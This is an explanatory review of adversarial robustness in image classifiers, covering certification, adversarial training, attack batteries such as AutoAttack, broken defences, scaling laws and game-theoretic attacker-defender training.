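# Whether adversarial training and attacker-defender loops can certify the robustness of vision models

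## What it means to certify an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each label, then return the label with the highest score. They make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but for most of them an attacker can find a change to a picture, often too small to notice, that turns a right answer into a wrong one. A picture deliberately changed this way is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that such changes fail.

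Researchers have pursued robustness in two ways. The first is adversarial training, which attacks the model while it is still learning and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. In an attacker-defender loop, the attacker also learns and improves along with the model. The second way is certified defence, which seeks a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer. Whether adversarial training, with or without a learning attacker, can replace a proof depends on some definitions, which are the same for plain classifiers and for vision-language models (models that take images and text together).

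### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation routine to find the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The method worked for every network and picture they tried. Security researchers had independently found the same weakness in simpler classifiers, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks.

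Szegedy's team also compared these changes with random noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers misread all of its adversarial examples, at a typical change of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the pictures. The team described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits.

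*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. A classifier adds up contributions from many pixels. If every pixel changes slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, these small effects add up, and their total grows with the number of pixels. This can happen without a deep network. The paper's linear model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25.

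Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a similar theorem for convolutional networks, the classic design for images, which slides small filters across the picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that when the weights are random, a single step along the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest) very probably flips the answer. The size of the step is of order 1/√d times the picture's length as a vector, where d is the number of input values. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much, and smooth nonlinear steps between layers. Because the theorem covers untrained networks, it doesn't settle whether a particular trained network is fragile, but it suggests that networks start out fragile and that training has to remove the fragility.

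### Threat models, norms and radii

A claim of robustness must specify what the attacker may do, called the threat model, because any classifier fails if the attacker may swap the picture for a different one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals (any wrong answer, or a particular one), knowledge and capabilities. They follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the network and the defence completely, which is known as the white-box setting.

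The attacker's capabilities usually take the form of a perturbation ball, the set of all changes whose size is at most some radius ε. A norm measures the size of a change as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a picture of two pixels, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey *SoK*, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L2 ball is a disc. The attacker can change every pixel by the full ε at once under L-infinity, whereas L2 limits the combined change, so the attacker can make either small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

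Radii such as 8/255 are written in 255ths because computers store each colour value as one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, so a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every value move by up to eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the L-infinity radius is 4/255. These radii are conventions from the earlier literature and are small enough that the true label should stay the same anywhere in the ball.

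Real attackers need not stay within a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but still use it because it is precise enough to analyze mathematically, and because a classifier that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too.

### Robustness at one picture

Brau and colleagues define a classifier f as ε-robust at a picture x if

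f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

Certification is difficult because the claim must hold for every picture in the ball. One counterexample refutes it, but testing many harmless changes does not prove it, because the ball is far too large to search completely. Even if the attacker may change each value only by whole levels, the 8/255 ball around a CIFAR-10 picture can contain 17^3072 pictures, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

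A linear classifier is one of the few cases where simple arithmetic can check the whole ball. Suppose there are 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the answer is "yes" when the weighted sum plus a constant is positive. Suppose also that this score is 0.3 for some picture. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker's strongest move is to shift every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. (Goodfellow's team proposed the same attack for neural networks, where it is only approximate.) This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 10ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.3/10 = 0.03, so the exact L-infinity radius is 0.03. This proves that no smaller change can flip the answer.

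At a radius of 8/255, or about 0.0314, the worst change lowers the score by 0.314, to about −0.014. This flips the prediction, so the classifier is not robust at that radius.

Now suppose a tester doesn't know the worst direction and moves each pixel up or down by 8/255 at random. The effect on the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of only about 0.01 (0.0314 × 0.01 × √1000). A failure needs a shift of 0.3, or thirty standard deviations. At least 979 of the 1,000 pixels would have to move the wrong way, which has a probability below 10^−250. The tester could run a billion trials, see no failure, and wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a milder case, in which a system fails once in a billion tries and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

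Whether the classifier is robust at this picture also depends on the norm. In L2, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, 0.3/0.316, or about 0.95. The classifier is therefore robust here at the leaderboard's L2 radius of 0.5 but not at its L-infinity radius of 8/255.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can work out the worst change to an image directly from a deep network's weights. An attack searches for a harmful change, usually by following the gradient towards a wrong answer, and the search can get stuck. If it finds nothing, the ball may contain no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. Carlini's group call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including those that nobody has thought of yet. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is a much better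 test than a stock one. Surviving several adaptive attacks justifies some confidence in a defence but does not prove that it is robust.

A certificate is a computed guarantee that a classifier's answer at one input stays the same for every change in a stated set. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a radius and searches for a proof of this. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore give up completeness and replace the network with a simpler object that overestimates its range of possible outputs, so they sometimes return "unknown".

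An image whose result is "unknown" may still be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example with a single handwritten 8. The looser method could prove only that the score for "2" would never exceed the score for "8" by more than 0.036, which leaves room for a wrong answer. A tighter version of the method, on the same network and picture, proved that the score for "2" always stays at least 0.179 below the score for "8", so the picture was robust even though the looser method could not prove it.

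### Three accuracies, and the true value between two of them

Definitions that apply to a single image become scores for a whole classifier when we measure the share of test images that meet them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also issues a certificate at the chosen radius.

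What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of pictures on which the model is right for every change in the ball. With a sound verifier, every picture that counts towards certified accuracy belongs to that share, and every picture in that share survives any attack inside the ball. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

More attacks can only lower the upper figure. The top CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues listed had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, their standard battery of four attacks, and 66.56% once its developers had added another. Better verifiers can only raise the lower figure. Maleki and Adibi began with an MNIST network on which one expensive verifier certified 22% of the pictures; running a cheap verifier first and the expensive one on the remainder brought this to 36%, against an upper bound of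 48%. The network was the same throughout. (Terms vary between papers, and this one uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share.)

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows how far apart the two figures can be. It compares two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one from adversarial training and one from certified training, which makes a network easier to verify.

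| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified training | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The verifier had up to ten minutes per picture. These figures put the robustness of the network from certified training at about 36%, with little uncertainty. For the other network, they allow almost any value between zero and 42%. The zero does not establish that the network is fragile. Li and colleagues report that networks with strong empirical defences often have high robustness when they are small enough for complete verification, but nobody has proved this for networks of this size.

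De Palma certified only the first 500 test pictures, so the last two columns of the table cover different samples. On another dataset in the same comparison, the certified figure (32.6%) is higher than the attack figure (32.30%), which could not happen if both covered the same pictures.

### Robust and certifiable are separate properties

Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no workable way to prove it. The adversarially trained network above could be an example. Conversely, every linear classifier is certifiable, because computing its exact radius takes one division, but that radius may be too small to be useful. If the score in the worked example were 0.003 instead of 0.3, the certificate would still be valid, but its radius would be 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness level.

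Making a model harder to attack doesn't by itself make it easier to certify, and making it certifiable can lower its clean accuracy. In De Palma's comparison, the drop was 23 points.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not that answer is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong about a picture can be certified to stay wrong. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both stable and correct, but measuring it requires labels, which test pictures have and pictures arriving at a deployed system do not.

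Each certificate also covers one input and one set of changes. A certified accuracy of 36% is an average over a test set, and the verifier has to be run again for each new image. A proof for L-infinity changes up to 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to rotation or to a change of 9/255.

The stated set of perturbations can itself be a bad choice. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST model with 87% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.4 and looked for changes within that radius that alter which digit the image shows. Their automated method searched for the closest picture of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. Human judges then relabelled the results, and the model agreed with them on 60% of the automated examples and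 12% of those the researchers made by hand. The certificates were all valid, because they guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even when the correct answer changed.

A radius of 0.4 is about 13 times as large as 8/255, and the assumption that the label doesn't change looks much safer for photographs at the usual radii. Choosing a better measure of distance doesn't solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks pictures of the same class as closer than pictures of other classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

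### What each approach can claim

Most work on robust image classifiers takes one of four approaches. The comparison below extends one by Brau's group. Attacker-defender loops belong with adversarial training, since a learned attacker is still a search method that can miss adversarial examples.

| Approach | How it works, in brief | Kind of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked pictures | No certificate; later attack tests give an upper bound on true robust accuracy |
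| Verification | Analyses a finished network, without changing it, at one picture and radius | A proof for that picture and radius, or "unknown"; a counterexample if the verifier is complete |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Limit how much the network can amplify any change to its input | A proved radius from a single run of the network, though possibly a tiny one |
| Randomized smoothing | Takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture | A radius that holds with a chosen level of confidence, for the voting classifier and not for the network inside it |

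## Adversarial training and what attack tests show

Almost every top-ranked classifier in the public robustness rankings comes from adversarial training. How much readers can trust their scores depends on how the training works and how hard people have tried to break the networks.

### Training against the worst change an attack can find

The standard form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote robust training as a minimum over a maximum:

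min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. S is the set of allowed changes, usually the L-infinity ball of radius ε, and δ is one change from that set. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over pictures. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum the defender chooses weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss low.

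Training approximates the inner maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative.) For each picture it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, which tells whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
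3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the network on the final picture with its original label.

In symbols, one round is x′ = Π[x + α · sign(∇L)], where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's team used a radius of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each, so a pixel with value 100 can range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 103 and its gradient stays positive, the first three steps move it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108.

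The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack and 50.0% under the seven-step PGD attack used in training. Running PGD for 20 steps lowered accuracy to 45.8%, so the seven-step attack had missed some adversarial examples.

### Why a low training loss is not a certificate

Let L* be the maximum loss in the ball around an image, and L_PGD the loss at the point where PGD stops. That point is in the ball, so L_PGD can never exceed L*. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing L_PGD does not necessarily reduce L*.

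As Mądry and colleagues point out, knowing that L* itself is small would guarantee robustness. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then p is above one half and the network chooses the correct label. So if L* is below ln 2 for a correctly labelled picture, no change within the ball can fool the network on that picture.

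Suppose the loss has two peaks in the ball, a broad one of height 0.2 and a narrow one of height 3, and every run of PGD climbs the broad one. The training program records a loss of 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 82% for the correct label. At the narrow peak, the correct label gets only 5%, and the network is wrong. The recorded loss would be the same if the narrow peak were twice as high. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising a proved upper bound on L*.

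Mądry's team looked for such hidden peaks by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team concluded that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. The test is decent evidence about gradient searches, but it provides little evidence about narrow peaks that such searches rarely reach.

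The outer step also lacks a theoretical guarantee. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true maximum is the right one for updating the weights. But the theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and adversarial training has neither. The team relied instead on seeing the loss keep falling during training.

Adversarial training can fail completely when its inner search is weak. Ten-step PGD multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine, so many researchers have tried using one step instead. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one-step training at a radius of 4/255 produced a CIFAR-10 network with 87.86% clean accuracy and 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same recipe at 8/255 produced 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The network had learned to resist only the one-step attack, a failure known as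 catastrophic overfitting. This failure can also depend on chance. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapses in half of its runs.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Because any single attack can get stuck, testers combine several that fail in different ways. AutoAttack, the battery behind the RobustBench leaderboard, comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The version that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes has these parts:

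- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, climbing the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD again, aimed at particular wrong labels and climbing a ratio of score differences. This ratio still gives a useful gradient when the network is so confident that the usual loss goes flat.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that hurt.

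AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. A picture counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. If one attack fools the network on pictures 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools it on pictures 4 to 8, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 20% under both together. The difference can be large in practice. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one network's accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

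A fixed set of attacks can fail against an unusual defence. The most common reason is gradient masking, where part of the defence makes the gradients zero or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. An adaptive attack works around that part. The attacker might replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (a technique called BPDA), or build adversarial examples on a similar network and try them on the defended one.

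Many defences looked strong until later analysis showed that they were ineffective. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty such defences in peer-reviewed papers. Breaking a single defence is so routine that attack papers usually break many at once. One paper broke ten in 2017, and others broke eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. Two defences at the bottom of the RobustBench list, published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020, have clean accuracies of 89% and 94%, but both fall below 0.3% under AutoAttack. A third, which replaces the network's usual activation functions, kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% when testers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

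Writing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, which limited how many defences got a proper test. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can write these attacks. Given a paper and its code, the best agent in March 2025 succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations. Another agent broke 75% of 24 simplified implementations written for teaching. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are best treated as a lower bound on what automated attackers can do now.

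### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, a small addition to an already trained network, shows how much an adaptive attack can matter even near the top of the leaderboard. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reasoned that small variations around a feature's mean carry little information about the picture but can help an attacker. They freeze an adversarially trained network and run the training set through it once to find the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel. Then they insert a filter before each activation function that replaces any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of its channel's mean with that mean. The filter leaves values further from the mean unchanged.

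Adding the filter to the best CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record, and barely reduced its clean accuracy. But the filter is flat around the mean, so the gradient there is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the filter would block. The filter still helped in both tests. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy was 53.56% with a mild filter and 51.56% without one. However, they ran these tests on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the one that set the record.

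RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the best known robust accuracy of the record network, after an attack with Auto-PGD and BPDA. The same network without the filter scores slightly higher, at 73.71%. Two other additions on the list also have lower robust accuracy than the same networks without them. One is MeanSparse on a different network, and the other is a block based on differential equations, from a defence published in 2021.

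| Addition to a CIFAR-10 network | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

These results remove the evidence that the additions help, but they don't prove that the additions make a network weaker. Every figure in the table is an upper bound on robustness, and the original networks may also have undiscovered weaknesses. In the first row, one better attack removed 2.18 points, more than the claimed gain of 1.57.

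### How far more computing power could go

The network under the MeanSparse record came from a study of whether scale alone could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common image network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets held 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, from generators set to seven levels of quality. One of their main formulas was

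L = A/N^r + B/D^s + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and r and s fitted exponents. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. B and E both depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets that the team had kept out of the fit.

According to these laws, earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same training budget as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of the size scored almost a point higher. The team then trained a larger network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

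That still appears to be the record. It led the RobustBench list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the lack of progress may reflect declining interest in the benchmark as much as a limit of the method.

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed. This prediction extrapolates very far from one family of networks on one small dataset, and it assumes that the training method stays the same. It is a good reason to doubt that more computing power will be enough, but it is little evidence of what a better method could do.

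Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the ceiling should be below 100%. They took the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of the research team and to GPT-4. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, meaning the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

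The team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, by assuming that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right. The match is suggestive, but it depends on three raters who all worked on the project. The estimate also doesn't measure how well people resist attacks, because the attack targeted the network rather than people.

The result casts some doubt on the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't change a picture's true label. The assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Without these invalid pictures, the record network's score rises to 79.49%, but it still misclassifies about 1,900 pictures that people can usually recognize.

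### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Papers on robustness seldom report how many more, because they compare new robust networks with older robust ones. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with standard networks, both the best published on each dataset and those of the same or similar design. CIFAR-100 in the table is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

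| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below best standard network | Points below similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but it is a rough estimate. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from earlier publications instead of retraining the networks, and about half of the matches pair a network with a related design rather than the same one. Counting only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the gap for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity grows slightly to 7.9.

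The best robust networks do better than these averages, but they are still less accurate than standard networks on ordinary pictures. Bartoldson's network correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best standard network.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason why the remaining failures are so hard to eliminate. For each class, they consider the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats but also vast numbers of images that look like noise to a person. They argue that if the set extends in almost every direction of image space, then any picture lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into it.

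To measure such a set, they repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence was high enough. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, mainly using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

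For an ordinary network, the set of CIFAR-10 images assigned to one class had an estimated dimension of about 3,060, close to the 3,072 values in each image. The estimate was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise lay further from those sets. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Images sampled from the most robust networks' sets sometimes looked like a dog or a horse, but only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

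The correlation is clear, but it does not show that high dimension causes the fragility. The researchers did not train a network to have a lower-dimensional set and then check whether it became more robust. Adversarial training could be changing both the dimension and the robustness.

The sampling method is another problem. In a fragile network, a tiny change to random noise produces 90% confidence, so the sampled images are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily the network is fooled, which is what it is supposed to explain.

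Salvatore and colleagues also give a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes a term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. For CIFAR-10, the total falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The trend is in the right direction, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the longest change inside the 8/255 ball is only 1.7 long, so the model doesn't explain why changes that small succeed. Dimension looks like a useful symptom to track, and perhaps a target for training, but it remains a hypothesis that dimension explains why the attacks work.

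### How much weight attack tests can bear

The history of broken defences makes attack tests look worse than they are, because most of the failures involved defences that did something other than plain adversarial training. Networks from adversarial training have held up well. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% in 2017, and the version on RobustBench, with nearly the same clean accuracy, stands at 44.04%. Eleven other adversarially trained entries on the list have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score, and the largest difference is 0.13 points. (Where the two figures are equal, it may just mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack.)

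Independent attacks also tend to agree. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for its networks that did not collapse, and 50.44% under a separate suite of strong attacks. For one small network on RobustBench, built for verification, the attacks can be checked against a proof. It scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a proved accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack failed to find existing adversarial examples for at most 40 of 10,000 images. This is close agreement, but a network designed to be easy to verify may also be unusually easy to attack thoroughly.

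Attack tests also work on networks too large for proofs. AutoAttack needs only a network's outputs and gradients, so it runs on large ImageNet networks. The best of these keeps 59.56% accuracy at 4/255 without additions such as MeanSparse. By contrast, the verifier in De Palma's comparison could not certify any pictures on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack is also much stronger than black-box attacks. In *RobustBlack* (2024), it succeeded on 26% to 28% of pictures against four large robust ImageNet networks, while two attacks without access to the networks' weights succeeded on about 1% or less.

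This is strong evidence for choosing between two networks or checking whether a training method works at all. It is much weaker for differences of a point or two, as MeanSparse showed, and for any design that interferes with gradients.

An attack test can't show which pictures are safe. Under AutoAttack, the record-holding CIFAR-10 network misclassified 26% of the test pictures, including those it got wrong without an attack. Nobody knows how many of the other 74% it would misclassify under a different attack.

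A score of 73.71% on 10,000 test pictures has a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way, but there is no formula for the error from attacks that nobody has tried.

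## What game theory says about attacker-defender training

Attack tests cover only existing attacks. Game theory describes what happens when an attacker and a defender keep adapting to each other, so in principle it can also cover untried attacks. Whether it does in practice depends on which choices each player is allowed and on whether training reaches the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

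### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The defender picks a classifier from a strategy set, such as all possible weights of a given network. The attacker picks an attack from its own strategy set, where an attack is a rule that assigns an allowed change to every labelled image. The payoff is the classifier's average error on the attacked images. The attacker tries to raise this error and the defender tries to lower it, so one side's gain is the other's loss and the game is zero-sum.

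A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opposing strategy. The attacker's best response is the strongest attack on a given classifier. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) defines a pure Nash equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In a mixed equilibrium, the players choose their strategies at random, and each player's probabilities are a best response to the other's.

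Suppose a defender reaches an exact equilibrium with an average error of 40%. Then no attack in the attacker's set can raise the average error above 40% on the distribution of images in the game. This guarantee covers even attacks in the set that nobody has ever run. But it does not show which images are safe, so it is not a certificate for any single image. It also doesn't cover attacks outside the set, such as rotations when the set is a norm ball. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't ensure a low error either, since the error there can be as high as 90%.

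### A loop that never settles

Suppose the attacker has two attacks, and the defender scores 90% against the attack it last trained on and 30% against the other.

| Defender | Against attack 1 | Against attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last trained on attack 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Last trained on attack 2 | 30% | 90% |
| Coin toss between the two | 60% | 60% |

After the defender trains on attack 1, the attacker's best response is attack 2, and accuracy drops to 30%. The defender retrains on attack 2 and gets back to 90%, but loses its resistance to attack 1, so the attacker switches back. This cycle repeats forever, and worst-case accuracy stays at 30%. A training log that records only accuracy against the latest attack would show 90% at the end of every round.

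The defender does better by keeping both networks and tossing a coin to choose between them for each image. If the attacker can't see the result, accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% against either attack. Even odds maximise the worst-case accuracy. If the defender uses the first network with probability p, accuracy is (30 + 60p)% against attack 1 and (90 − 60p)% against attack 2, and the smaller figure is largest at p = 1/2. At equilibrium, the attacker also tosses a coin to choose between the two attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to larger tables of known attacks and defences, and solves the resulting games by linear programming.

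The 60% holds only for the game in the table, where the attacker uses one attack on all the images. The table's numbers would fit a set of ten images where attack 1 fools both networks on image 10 and one network on images 4 to 9, while attack 2 fools both on image 1 and one on images 2 to 7. An attacker who picks the better attack for each image would always fool the system on images 1 and 10 and fool it half the time on the other eight, which would reduce accuracy to 40%. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If the system tosses a new coin for every query, an attacked image that only one network gets right has a 1/32 probability of being classified correctly on all five of five attempts.

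*A Learning Approach to Secure Learning* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2017), an early paper on learned attackers, ruled out this kind of cycle by assumption. It trained one network to generate adversarial examples and another to clean up images before they reached the classifier. It proved that the set of misclassified images shrinks if the cleaning network repairs some adversarial examples and never spoils an image that the classifier already got right. The second condition fails in the two-attack example, where retraining causes errors on images that were previously classified correctly.

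Fictitious play, a standard remedy for cycling, has each side respond to the whole history of the other side's moves instead of just the latest one. Pinot and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for image datasets.

### When adversarial training fails to converge

The example above cycles because of its particular numbers, but Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can also fail to converge in a simple statistical model. A linear classifier separates two classes. The features are independent within each class, and feature i has mean +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. The defender minimises the soft-SVM loss, which penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right, plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker may move each feature by up to ε.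 A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, since the attacker can then cancel or reverse its mean.

In each round, the attacker finds the most damaging change for the current weights, and the defender trains to the optimum on the changed data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.01 in the positive class and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. While the feature's weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02 and the mean becomes −0.01, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. In the next round, the attacker adds 0.02 to the original mean, making it 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-robust feature never keeps a weight of the same sign in two consecutive rounds. For data with one robust feature and many non-robust ones, the weights never converge if each non-robust mean is below ε/2, the variances are bounded, and the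 weight penalty is large enough.

The same game has a pure equilibrium. Every equilibrium gives the same classifier, which puts zero weight on the non-robust features. At equilibrium, the attack shifts each non-robust feature by its mean, so the feature averages zero in both classes and the defender can learn nothing from it.

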